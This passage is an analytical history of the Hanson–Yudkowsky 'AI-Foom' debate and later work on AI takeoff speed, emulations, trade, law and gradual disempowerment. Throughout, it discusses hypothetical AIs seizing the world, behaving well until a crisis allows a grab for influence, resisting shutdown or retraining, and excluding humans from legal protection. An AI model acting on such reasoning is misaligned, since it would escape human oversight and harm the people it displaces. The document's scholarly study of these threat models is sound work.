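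Yudkowsky's first reaction to the comparison was, roughly, "With a mouse?" He took it more seriously after reading Engelbart's proposal, and replied in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* that a word processor helps with typing and rearranging text, but the hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that no software had touched. If Engelbart expected his tools to make people 20% better at inventing the next tools, and typing was only a tenth as important to that work as he thought, the real gain was 2%. Hanson asked whether he really believed that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive. Yudkowsky said this was the wrong measure, because office work does not produce better computers and only the part of the gain that goes back into invention counts towards k.

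Engelbart's team also depended on outsiders for its chips, its electricity and most of its ideas. Yudkowsky calculated that if a group produces 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%, so it might as well sell its product.

He made up these percentages as an illustration, and it is easy to choose a low k for a project already known to have failed. But the reply does explain how Engelbart could have been right about computers and still not have come close to taking over the world. By the same reasoning, an AI program that does a tenth of the work on its successor is in much the same position as the mouse, and a sudden takeoff by one project can begin only when machines do nearly all of that work.

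### Whether the gains would stay in one place

On 30 November, Hanson wrote in *Stuck In Throat* that the part of Yudkowsky's position he found hardest to accept was how fast an AI would improve. As he understood it, an AI would go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, perhaps doubling its abilities every hour. That was far outside any earlier trend and faster than most AI researchers he had spoken to expected. The speed mattered because a week is shorter than one team's usual lead over another, and shorter than the time others need to react.

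So the disagreements about speed and locality were the same disagreement. A project two weeks ahead of its rivals can finish a week-long takeoff before they start, but even a year's lead is not enough if the takeoff lasts two years.

Hanson had already listed factors that affect how far the winner of a competition gets ahead. *Friendliness Factors* says that leads grow when success depends on a few crucial choices, when earlier wins help with later ones, and when the first to arrive can easily seize something. They shrink when competitors buy from one another, share standards, or can see what the others are doing. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added several factors, including how differently the competitors are designed and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought these two, together with the way earlier wins help with later ones, explained why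 human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

The two men also drew different lessons from human evolution. In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky imagined a believer and a sceptic watching the first humans appear. The sceptic is sure chimpanzees will keep up, because they share 95% of their genes with humans and, even if they are worse at everything, humans will still gain by trading with them. Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell behind because genes do not pass between species, so the improvements in human brains could spread only as humans themselves did. Farming and industry also spread by imitation, he argued, so the first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads. He asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading to other AIs in the same way.

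Yudkowsky thought that the AIs of different projects would be built too differently to share much, and that even if they did share, people would be left out because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. A group of AIs might then trade with one another, take off together and leave humanity behind. This is a serious point, but in making it he conceded part of his position, because the danger comes from many AIs at once, with no single project outgrowing the rest.

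His other argument was that a project becomes harder to catch as it does more for itself. *Total Nano Domination* describes a factory that can build anything from atoms, including solar cells and more factories, so its owner no longer has to wait for suppliers. If the owner also has emulated researchers who think ten thousand times faster than people, a lead of fifty minutes gives them nearly a year of extra work, in which they may find a way to think faster still. Yudkowsky wanted to show that competition becomes less stable when research and manufacturing happen in the same place. He did not expect events to go like this, because he thought somebody would build a dangerous AI first.

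Hanson answered with parts of his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky* (autarky means self-sufficiency). He argued that people who write about the future keep imagining small, self-sufficient groups, perhaps because our ancestors lived in them. They expect independent colonies in space, though colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier and hardly anyone wants those. He acknowledged that small isolated groups can do more than they once could, but said that groups that trade have also improved and can do far more. Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that atomic-scale factories would become increasingly automatic, but pointed out that an automatic factory can still buy its parts from another.

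Hanson was probably right about factories. But a project can buy everything it uses and still keep its best ideas secret, and the harder question is for how long. Shulman pointed out that firms and armies often keep technical secrets for months or longer. Hanson had claimed only that human projects leak far more than humans did to chimpanzees, which is true but of little help in judging whether a secret lasts a week or a year.

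### A ten-person project

The following example combines the two accounts, though it does not come from the debate. Ten people are working on a kind of AI, and a thousand others are working on the same problem elsewhere. The ten spend a year finding a method that doubles their research speed.

Hanson would start with the thousand researchers outside the project. The project's ten people now do the work of twenty, which raises the whole field's output by about 1%, from 1,010 researcher-years per year to 1,020. If they keep their results secret for another year, they will have twenty researcher-years of private work, which the other thousand can do in about a week. A thousand people can also gain far more from the method than ten can, so the project would probably benefit most from licensing it.

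Yudkowsky would ask how the method affects the search for the next one. If it helps only in the way a word processor does, the second method might add half as much speed as the first, the third half as much as the second, and so on. The project would then end up at three times its original speed, still tiny beside the rest of the field. But if the project has built a program to do its research, and the method improves the part that comes up with ideas, further doublings may follow. After six more, the project would be 128 times as fast as at the start and would do more research than everyone else combined. How long this takes depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before.

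| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for six more doublings |
|---|---|
| The same | Just under 1 year |
| Twice as much | 6 years |
| Three times as much | 31 years |

If each doubling takes the same amount of work, leaks make almost no difference. Suppose every method becomes public six months after the project finds it. The others double their speed in the sixth month, and the project overtakes them about three days later than it would have without leaks. If each doubling takes two or three times as much work as the one before, the first method becomes public before the project has found its second, and the project never gets more than one method ahead.

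The one-year figure also assumes, generously, that a thousand other researchers find nothing comparable in the meantime and that only thinking takes time. If experiments that can't be sped up took half of the original year, the six doublings would take three and a half years.

Both men could have accepted this arithmetic, but they would still have disagreed about its inputs, above all how quickly improvements get harder to find. Neither estimated that rate. Their dispute about method only determined where each looked for an answer. Hanson looked at past innovations, which had mostly been small and had mostly spread to others, and Yudkowsky looked at how an AI's design would differ from any of them.

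### Knowledge or architecture

Lenat drew a different lesson from Eurisko than Yudkowsky did. He concluded that programs learned slowly because they had too little knowledge, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand until it had enough to read and ask questions on its own. Yudkowsky said Lenat was wasting his life on it. Hanson, who had spent nine years as a computer researcher, defended Lenat in *I Heart Cyc*. He argued that anyone who admired Eurisko as much as Yudkowsky did should take Lenat's conclusion seriously.

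If Lenat was right, a sudden takeoff is much less likely. Yudkowsky expected success to come from deep insights into architecture, the basic design of a mind, and a small team might have such an insight before anyone else. But knowledge accumulates in small pieces from many sources, and several projects can share or buy it. Hanson also doubted that a single measure of "smarts" could describe what very different AIs can do. An AI with an excellent design might still need years to learn enough about chemistry, law or the people it dealt with.

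Yudkowsky thought Cyc's designers had mistaken the visible part of thinking for the whole. The word "apple" is like a lever that one person can pull in another's mind. It works because both people have a visual system that can picture an apple upside down, which people could do long before they knew such a system existed. A computer that stores sentences about apples has the lever without the machinery behind it. This is a strong criticism of typing in facts by hand but a weaker one of Hanson's general claim, because a machine that acquired its knowledge another way might still need an enormous amount of it.

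### Brain emulation as the likelier path

Hanson did not expect hand-coded AI to come first. Most experienced AI researchers thought it was many decades away, while reasonable projections put whole brain emulation about two to six decades away. *Emulations Go Foom* describes how he thought emulation would arrive. If a project cost a trillion dollars and had a 1% chance of success, it might be worth the money to society, but no investor would believe in it. If it cost a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within ten years. Once one group had a sane emulation that could talk, investment would increase sharply, and Hanson could not see how the leader could then be much more than a year ahead.

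Hanson thought the first emulation would probably cost too much to be useful. Engineers would cut the cost, quickly at first and then through many small savings, and someone would begin selling emulated workers when they cost less than the people in some profession. As in Hanson's 1998 model of machine workers, wages would then fall and the economy would settle into much faster growth, while people who owned shares or computers became much richer. The leading firm might make trillions of dollars, and its home country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but Hanson thought neither would gain much more than that.

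Yudkowsky objected that nobody could make an emulation thousands of times more efficient without understanding how it worked, and that anyone who did understand it could also make it more intelligent. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably copy the brain in far more detail than necessary, so large efficiency gains would be easy. Yudkowsky also said that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed, and said this was why he wanted a specific reason to expect any particular FOOM to be fast.

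Shulman tried to supply a reason in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. Once a project can run an emulated engineer for less than it would cost to hire one, it no longer depends on the supply of human experts. It can copy its best people and set them to work on improving emulation. He let s stand for the research done so far, h for the project's hardware and e for the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. The efficiency e depends on s, because research makes the software better, so

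rate of increase of s = h × e(s)

Shulman argued that steady doubling would require e to depend on s in a very particular way, and that a project that got ten times the hardware would see an immediate explosion. The second claim is not quite right, because in this equation ten times the hardware makes everything ten times faster, but progress that was going to fade still fades. Even so, the speed is what matters for a race. If a government gave a project a thousand times more hardware, a year's progress would take about nine hours, and rivals would have very little time to respond.

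Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion". Making a valuable product brings in wealth, but other people also have wealth they can spend on research. Yudkowsky replied that the leader would get its researchers at cost while everyone else paid the market price. Hanson told him to look up opportunity cost, meaning what you give up by using something yourself instead of selling it. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and customers will pay $100. On Hanson's view, a firm that uses the engineer for its own research gives up $100, the same as its rivals would pay.

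This holds if the firm can run only a fixed number of engineers, or if it has competitors who sell the same thing. But a monopolist can rent another computer and make another copy without turning any customer away, so an extra engineer costs it only $10. Shulman and Yudkowsky were therefore right about the period when only one project has cheap emulations, and Hanson was right about everything after it. The length of that period again depends on leaks.

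Miller, the only other economist in the debate, came down somewhere between them. He noted that a rival expecting an eventual profit could borrow what it needed, so the leader's income alone would not keep others out. Shulman answered that this works only while lenders trust the law to get their money back. In his post *Billion Dollar Bots*, Miller suggested that the first emulation would appear early and run badly. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours, enough to show that emulation was possible. The emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Everyone would then know what was coming years before it was cheap enough to matter. Miller thought governments would respond by racing each other, and much of the later debate was about whether such a world could stay peaceful.

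### The collected volume and its readers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published the debate in 2013 as a free e-book of more than 700 pages. The book also includes a live debate from 2011 and a technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. A few posts are out of order, and at least one date is wrong. The book dates the post *AI Go Foom* to 10 November, but that post quotes another from 18 November.

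The book also contains a summary by Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI risk. According to Dai and Crowley's LessWrong wiki page, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Muehlhauser asked him for it in the spring of 2012, and Sotala had a draft ready that November. Sotala, an outsider to the debate, needed 56 pages to summarize the two sides' arguments, which suggests that the original is hard to follow.

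Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, wrote a short comment for Econlib (2013). He agreed with Hanson that if superintelligence came, it would come gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson took the idea seriously. He wrote that very intelligent people do not make themselves more intelligent, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes always level off. His readers answered both points well. People cannot edit their own brains, whereas an AI might be able to edit its program. And knowing that a process will level off is not enough to predict where it will do so. One commenter, signing as Carl, gave nuclear weapons and spacecraft as cases in which human technology levelled off, if at all, far beyond anything in nature.

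The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote the most careful review, *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013). He found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing for most of the book, although he thought both men might be badly wrong. In his view, Hanson extended past trends while Yudkowsky reasoned from mechanisms. As a statistician, he was not persuaded by Hanson's forecast, which was based on about three changes in the growth rate. But he was also uneasy about the dialogue between the believer and the sceptic, which reminded him of people who argue that they must be right because everyone laughs at them, as everyone laughed at Galileo.

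Häggström was not sure that Yudkowsky had fully answered the point about Engelbart. He suggested that writing might make up 2% of research, and the thinking an AI does in its own "brain" 90%. Improving the writing would soon stop helping, but so might improving the thinking, because the remaining 10% of the work would limit progress. The difference between the two is larger than he implied. If writing took no time, research would go about 2% faster, whereas if the thinking took no time, it would go ten times faster. That is a very large gain, but to exceed it the AI would also have to speed up the laboratories, suppliers and factories. Häggström thought that a sufficiently improved AI might find ways to do this, but he saw no reason why the same hope should not apply to the word processor.

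## Whether law, trade and property would protect people

In 2008 Hanson expected the institutions that already let strangers live together, such as law, trade and property, to keep protecting people even if AIs became far more capable than them, whether in one project or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky expected these institutions to fail in that case unless the AIs cared about people for their own sake.

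The difference was already visible in the comments on Hanson's *Friendliness Factors*, which was written as though a competitor who came to dominate the others was "unfriendly" by definition. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to describe what a mind wants, so a mind more powerful than all the others could be quite friendly if it didn't kill people or tell them what to do. Hanson changed his wording, but he still looked for safety in the balance between competitors. One factor he listed was that firms with large shares in one another may care less which of them wins. He later gave similar advice to people facing machine competitors, telling them to own part of what replaces them.

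### War and the single winner

In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson argued that every big technology makes some people richer than others, so anyone can describe it as a war. He thought this was dangerous because a total war exists once a large enough group believes it does. If each side expects the other to seize everything, neither can safely share or trade. He wanted firms that developed brain emulations to seek ordinary profits and come to depend on one another, and he asked people not to start a war by talking carelessly about one.

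Yudkowsky replied by imagining an unfriendly AI that has atomic-scale manufacturing when nobody else does. It can share and trade, which is worth 10 units to it, or take over the universe, which is worth 1,000. He expected it to take over. He made up the numbers and left out the chance of failure, though with these numbers the omission hardly matters. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, trying is still worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If the universe were worth only 15 units to it, it would need a chance of at least two in three. So the argument depends on how much more the AI values taking over than trading.

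He agreed that expectations alone could cause a war if one project would pull ahead only when the others stopped sharing, and he thought nanotechnology was probably like this. With AI, he expected that somebody might become able to take over even after everyone had shared what they knew.

Yudkowsky feared a world without any central authority. In *Singletons Rule OK*, he wrote that powers able to attack one another would waste much of the universe on defence and on racing to seize what was left. He also argued that nobody in such a world could stop the owner of a distant computer from torturing the minds inside it. Even if AI could not improve itself quickly enough to take over, he would want emulated people to set up a common constitution, perhaps under majority control.

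Hanson was not sure that a singleton would be bad, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one. He told Yudkowsky that a plan to build an AI that takes over the world sounds like a declaration of war to everyone else, however kind the plan is. Yudkowsky answered that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. This did not meet the objection, since ordinary trade would hardly reassure a government that believed in the plan. Shulman gave a more practical answer in the comments on an earlier post, where he suggested that states could use treaties backed by inspection to avoid a race to build such an AI.

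### Shared law or shared values

Hanson set out his alternative in October 2009, when he thought two groups had missed the main point about robots. He had asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want, and most preferred weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. About two dozen experts at a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit would accept very capable robots, but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values.

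He asked his readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place where others paid for their skills, sold them good things cheaply and did not rob them. They would not pick a country whose people were short and sickly, or spend much time on surveys of its people's values. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, he argued, people should likewise want them to be able and law-abiding. Later, when people have no skills left to sell, they will be like someone choosing a country to retire to, and what will matter is whether the robots respect property. If robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on a "retirement income" in a world they no longer understand.

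Law has another advantage over values, because outsiders can check whether it is obeyed. They can find out, with difficulty, whether a company gave its workers proper breaks, but they can almost never find out whether all its decisions serve human welfare. Most people therefore judge companies by their conduct, even though they judge their friends by their values. They might have to judge AIs by conduct too, especially AIs that someone else built, but this works only while the rest of humanity has some say.

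Yudkowsky had already stated his main reply in December 2008. Hanson had written in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures can cooperate. Yudkowsky expected AIs to cooperate better than people, because they could inspect one another's programs, and he feared that they would "cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems." On this view, AIs obey a law because each needs the others or can be hurt by them, so they would have no such reason to obey laws that protect people if people can neither help nor hurt them.

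Hanson's argument holds only if AIs cannot exclude people from the law's protection without weakening it for themselves. This could be true, since an AI that expects newer models to overtake it may not want a precedent for robbing the obsolete. But people have often denied others the legal protections they kept for themselves. In the nineteenth century, American settlers took land from Native Americans while their own courts protected property among the settlers well. AIs that could verify one another's intentions might find such an exclusion even easier to maintain.

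### What comparative advantage guarantees

People who expect trade to protect humans often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle associated with the economist David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in how much of one thing they give up to make another. For example, if an AI is better than a person at both writing reports and inspecting houses, both can still gain from trade if the person gives up fewer reports for each house inspected.

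| | Reports per day | Inspections per day | Reports given up per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

If the person and the AI trade one report for one inspection, both are better off. The person can spend the day inspecting and get five reports, instead of the one she could have written. The AI gets five inspections for five reports, when doing them itself would have taken as long as writing ten reports.

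But there is only one AI in this example. Suppose anyone can rent another for $10 a day. It does fifty inspections for that price, or 20 cents each, so nobody will pay a person more. Her five inspections earn $1 a day. Reports now cost 10 cents each, so she still earns ten times as much by inspecting as by writing, just as the principle implies. If food and shelter cost her $5 a day, she cannot live on it. In general, when a machine can do the same work,

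highest wage = cost of the machine × (person's output / machine's output)

which here is $10 × 5/50, or $1. If the machine's cost halves every two years, as Hanson assumed for computers in his growth model, the wage falls to about 3 cents after ten years.

The price of an AI therefore matters more for wages than its ability. If AIs were scarce and rented for $1,000 a day, the same person could earn $100. This does not contradict Hanson, whose 1998 model allowed wages to fall below subsistence.

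Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2024, when some enthusiasts for rapid AI development were citing Ricardo as a reason not to worry. He wrote that Ricardo's arithmetic holds only if everyone's labour continues to exist. Like Hanson, he used the example of horses, whose work is not always worth the hay they need to live. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but they valued the land more than the trade. A person who ignores the machines and grows her own food could be displaced in the same way, because the machines may have a more profitable use for the land and sunlight she needs.

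### Living from capital

Hanson answers that people could live off the shares, land or computers they own instead of wages. Eight billion people living on $10,000 a year would spend $80 trillion, most of what the world now produces. In an economy a thousand times larger, the same amount would be less than 0.1% of output. This income would help only people who own such assets, so everyone else would need a gift, a pension or a government willing to tax the owners.

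The owners also need someone to enforce their claims. In the comments on *Emulations Go Foom*, Shulman argued that a stronger group usually restrains itself partly because it can trade with the weaker one or tax it. That reason disappears when the weaker group's labour is worth less than the cost of keeping it alive. He also pointed out that most genocides of the previous century had involved robbing and murdering a minority that was richer than its neighbours. Humans could starve even after a peaceful vote to share everything equally. If a trillion emulations each lived on $100 a year, an equal share might be a few hundred dollars, which would be comfortable for an emulation but too little for a human to survive on.

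Hanson told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. Miller, an economist, said yes. He argued that war is rare today mostly because it is not profitable, and that people kill readily enough when it is. Hanson agreed that war can be profitable but said nobody had given a good reason to expect profitable war in his scenario, where a cheaper technology displaces an older one as usual.

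Shulman gave a reason the next day in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, which imagines millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, renting space on a company's computers and earning just enough to pay for it. A new programming language arrives, and copies of another programmer, Bob, learn it and outbid them. The Alices will soon lose their hardware and die. They are numerous and skilled, and many other emulations expect the same fate. Shulman asked whether they would go quietly or try to take the capital that could save them. If they would go quietly, whoever controlled such obedient workers could use an army of them to seize the world. Human owners would therefore lose in both cases, either to a revolt or to the person who controlled the emulations.

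This is a serious difficulty for Hanson, but it does not prove him wrong. Real governments keep order without near-total obedience, and a law that gave every emulation a modest retirement would remove the Alices' reason to revolt. Someone would have to pay for that retirement before competition drove the emulations' wages to the minimum.

In *Two Visions Of Heritage*, Hanson also conceded that future people would not enforce a system that granted most of their income to a few "ancients" from our time. He thought they would probably enforce limited rights, such as those to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves, and that even a tiny share would be plenty. Yudkowsky asked exactly how the poor majority would throw out the old legal system. This matters because Hanson's argument requires the majority to reject the large claims but still honor the small ones.

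Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that a superintelligence would not necessarily spare humanity just because it would lose little by doing so. Earth intercepts about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up only that fraction if it left a gap for Earth. He compared this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but would not necessarily give.

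Yudkowsky was right that an AI would not have a reason to protect people just because doing so took few resources. But a weak reason would then be enough, such as a slight fondness for people or a small risk of punishment by other AIs. So the two men disagreed about whether an AI would have even a weak reason. Yudkowsky thought it would not unless somebody had solved the problem of giving an AI its goals.

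### AI risk as an agency problem

In March 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. People would hand more and more decisions to AIs trained to improve measurable results, such as reported profits or satisfaction. The measures would increasingly diverge from what people wanted, and eventually people could no longer correct them. Some AIs might also learn to seek influence and behave well only until a crisis gave them an opportunity.

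Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treated this as a version of the principal–agent problem in economics. A principal, such as a shareholder, hires an agent, such as a manager, who knows more and wants different things. The agent can use this advantage to get more than the pay needed to attract him, and economists call the excess an agency rent. Hanson argued that the large literature on such problems gave no reason to expect disaster from smarter agents. He imagined a rich or royal twelve-year-old choosing people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and wrote that it is "far from obvious" that the child does worse by choosing a more capable agent (quoted in Armstrong, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*).

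A textbook-style example shows why an economist might think so. A project pays its owner $100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds half the time if the manager is lazy and 80% of the time if he works, but working takes effort that he values at $6 and the owner cannot see. To make work worthwhile for him, she has to offer a bonus of at least $20 for success, since working raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points and 30% of $20 is $6. He then expects $16, of which $10 is rent, meaning pay beyond the value of his effort. She keeps $64 on average, instead of the $50 she would get with a lazy manager. If an abler manager's work brings success 95% of the time, the necessary bonus falls to about $13.33, his rent falls to under $7, and she keeps about $82.

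The example also leaves out what worried Christiano. The manager can be lazy, but he cannot take the $100, because somebody outside the model enforces the contract. This was Armstrong's main reply. He thought Hanson had answered a separate question from whether institutions could detect and punish abuses by powerful AIs, and he would not count on them to do so. The case of Edward V fits Hanson's example uncomfortably well. Edward became king of England in 1483, aged twelve, with his capable uncle Richard as protector. Within three months Richard was king, and Edward was never seen again.

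A reader of Armstrong's post objected that Hanson had asked about the average case, while the danger comes from the worst case. If a thousand AIs each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to seize power and succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Their owners could be better off on average until then.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature and concluded that its models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and that small changes in the assumptions change the results. They also thought rents were too narrow a measure, since a disaster may hurt many people who never hired the AI. Their conclusions weaken Hanson's claim that the literature contradicts Christiano, but do not support Christiano either. Carlier and Davidson still thought such models were useful, because rents are one way AIs could gradually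 accumulate wealth and influence.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson also argued that people would know more about the problem later, so they needed a special reason to spend much effort on it early. That was reasonable when hardly anyone used AI agents. But *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes commercial systems that browse the internet and carry out complex tasks with little supervision, so people can now study the details that Hanson wanted to wait for.

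Kolt, a legal scholar, accepts Hanson's starting point and uses both agency theory and the common law of agency, but he doubts that employers' usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties will be enough. These work less well on a system that makes very large numbers of decisions, very quickly, in ways nobody can interpret. The economic framework is useful here, but Kolt uses it to call for new rules and technical tools rather than to reassure readers.

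### Contracts and property for AIs

Law can bind AIs directly only if they have something to lose. In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey examine what courts could do when a robot causes harm. Compensation, punishment and deterrence are all difficult to apply to robots because the law developed them for people and companies. A robot with no money cannot pay damages, and a fine deters it only if its designers designed it to avoid fines. A court can fine the owner instead, but this helps little once the owner has lost control of the robot.

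Some scholars have proposed giving advanced AIs limited legal rights to protect people. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argued in 2024 that people and AIs with different goals would start in a prisoner's dilemma. People would want to switch off or retrain the AIs, the AIs would want to prevent it, and each side would be tempted to strike first. Salib and Goldstein proposed letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then gain from repeated trade, and an AI with savings and a future income would have a reason to avoid conflict. Hanson took a similar position in 2008, when he preferred free emulations that rented or borrowed their bodies.

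The proposal works only while AIs expect to gain enough from future trade with people. Suppose that trade is worth $5 a year to an AI. If the AI values next year's money about 5% less than this year's, all its future trade is worth roughly $100. Suppose it could instead try to seize $100 of human property, with a 50% chance of success and no gain if it fails. The attempt is worth only $50, so the AI trades. But once human work is worth just $1 a year to it, future trade is worth roughly $20, so it attacks. Rights might therefore prevent an attack while people still have something to sell, which could be long enough to work out better protection. But rights would also let AIs accumulate wealth, which they could use to stop depending on people.

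### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and several colleagues used economic reasoning to reach a safety conclusion in their January 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment". They asked what happens if AIs become better and cheaper than people at one task after another, without any AI rebelling or making a sudden jump.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and spread it. As AIs take over these roles, that need weakens, and people have less influence over these institutions because refusing to cooperate matters less. The losses also reinforce one another. Companies that have replaced their staff can use their wealth to influence the law, and a government that taxes machines has less reason to listen to voters.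 Firms and countries that keep humans in charge out of caution fall behind competitors that hand control to AIs.

Most of this matches Hanson's picture of competition among many owners with no single winner. But Hanson counted on property and law to survive the end of human labour, whereas Kulveit and his colleagues treat them as dependent on that labour.

An economist can object that institutions often survive the conditions that created them. States that live on oil revenue need their taxpayers less, and many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Governments also pay pensioners, who do not work, but pensioners vote and have working children, so they are imperfect evidence of what happens to people whom nobody needs. If AIs obey their owners, people could also ask them for warnings and for help in resisting the change. That would help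 only if people could agree to act together, because anyone who held back alone would still suffer the consequences.

People can also lose their share of wealth without theft. Suppose people spend 2% of their wealth each year, while funds run by AIs earn the same return and reinvest all of it. The ratio of human wealth to the funds' wealth halves in about 34 years. Each person could grow richer every year while humanity's share of total wealth fell close to zero. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends partly on whether one wants people to be in charge or only to be comfortable.

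### AIs as descendants

Hanson has increasingly argued that people should not expect to stay in charge. His list of media appearances, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, includes an August 2023 article headlined "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". He regards AIs as descendants who inherit our culture instead of our genes. He sees little reason to demand a guarantee that they will share our values, just as parents do not usually demand one for their great-grandchildren.

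Hanson argued that much of the fear of AI is a fear of the future. In *Overcoming Bias*, he asked readers to imagine that humanity permanently prevents any AI that might take control. Human descendants would still change. Over enough generations they would probably hold values that we would find strange, and they too would push aside the old.

The comparison is fair where change is concerned. But children share most of their parents' nature without anybody designing it, and they depend on adults for years while they learn to live with others. A machine trained on human writing inherits a great deal of knowledge, but this does not show that it inherits concern for anyone. Hanson's phrase is also easier to accept if the descendants leave their parents alive, so it still depends on his earlier claims about law and property.

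In 2008, under *Two Visions Of Heritage*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what good thing he expected to find in the future even if almost nobody there valued it. If the answer was "nothing", Yudkowsky wrote, people should take almost any risk to prevent such a future. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of changed values, he suggested emulations that are only mildly upset by death because many recent copies of them live on. He could understand that attitude, and it didn't seem terrible to him.

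Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about both facts and values, as two imaginary cases show. In the first, the AIs kill everyone for the land. Both men would object to that, so their dispute about whether it will happen is factual. The answer depends on how easily AIs could exclude people from their law, and on whether people would have any bargaining power left. In the second, the AIs honour every contract, the last humans live long and wealthy lives, and the universe then fills with busy creatures who care about nothing that we care about. Hanson might call that a success, while Yudkowsky would call it the loss of nearly everything, and no evidence about trade or property could settle that disagreement.

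## Where the discussion moved after 2008

Within months of the 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky stopped sharing a blog. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, which started with his posts from Overcoming Bias. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his own blog and later moved it to Substack. They still answered each other now and then, and they debated in person in 2011, but each now wrote mainly for his own readers.

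### LessWrong and the end of SL4

LessWrong gave each member a "karma" score based on other members' votes. Members also shared a canon called the Sequences, essays on evidence, language, bias, ethics and AI that Yudkowsky had written almost daily from 2006 to 2009. SL4's members had often repeated the same arguments, but on LessWrong someone could answer a newcomer's familiar mistake with a link to the essay about it. However, a critic who rejected one of Yudkowsky's premises might have to read several hundred essays before anyone believed the critic had understood it. Because Yudkowsky had written nearly all of the essays, a new member could read for months without meeting an economist's argument.

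The canon drew many people into the field. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to work on AI safety. Some members of the group found the reverence for him embarrassing. In 2012, readers of an admiring short history of the subject complained that it treated Yudkowsky like a figure in a school textbook, and one warned that this was why outsiders accused them of worshipping him. Another begged the writer to stop calling the group's decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) the most advanced in the world, and the text now calls it some of the most interesting.

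Activity on the SL4 mailing list declined as LessWrong grew. In March 2011 a subscriber proposed formally closing the list and got a muted response. He wrote again that spring to compare activity on several sites, and estimated that LessWrong was roughly a thousand times as active as SL4. He then unsubscribed, and later reported that only spam had followed his last message. Former members disagreed about why the list had declined. One blamed the minor inconvenience of subscribing. He didn't mind it himself, but he thought many of his readers would, so he had posted comments on Overcoming Bias instead. The subscriber who had proposed closing the list thought that repetition and a lack of links and moderation had done more harm. Another member offered to copy the SL4 and Extropians archives to a searchable site, but complained that nobody had sent him the files.

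### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, and explained why he would not recommend giving it money. LessWrong's members gave the post one of the highest scores in the site's history, though many of them supported the institute.

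The institute wanted to prove that a goal was good and then build an AI to pursue it. Karnofsky thought any such proof might contain a mistake, which could be catastrophic if a very powerful AI acted on it. He suggested keeping AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which shows the best route but lets the driver decide whether to take it. A far more capable program could answer questions in the same way, and people could ask it how to make an agent safe. Karnofsky also thought the institute's case depended on too many separate claims. If five independent claims are each 80% likely, the chance that all five are true is 33%.

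Yudkowsky replied in June that a tool able to plan a cure for cancer has to search through an enormous number of plans and rank them by some criterion. If the criterion is wrong, the people reading the plan may not notice, because they needed the tool to work out consequences they could not work out themselves. This is a good answer where checking a plan is as hard as making one, but a weaker one where checking is easy, as with a route or a mathematical proof. In 2016 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen added the economic objection that agents would be more useful than tools, so competition would push people to build them. Companies did begin to sell agents once their language models were good enough.

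Karnofsky also complained that the institute had few endorsements from impressive outsiders and little work that outsiders could judge. Its director, Muehlhauser, conceded much of this. The institute was already changing, and by March 2012 it had more peer-reviewed publications due that year than it had published in the previous eleven years.

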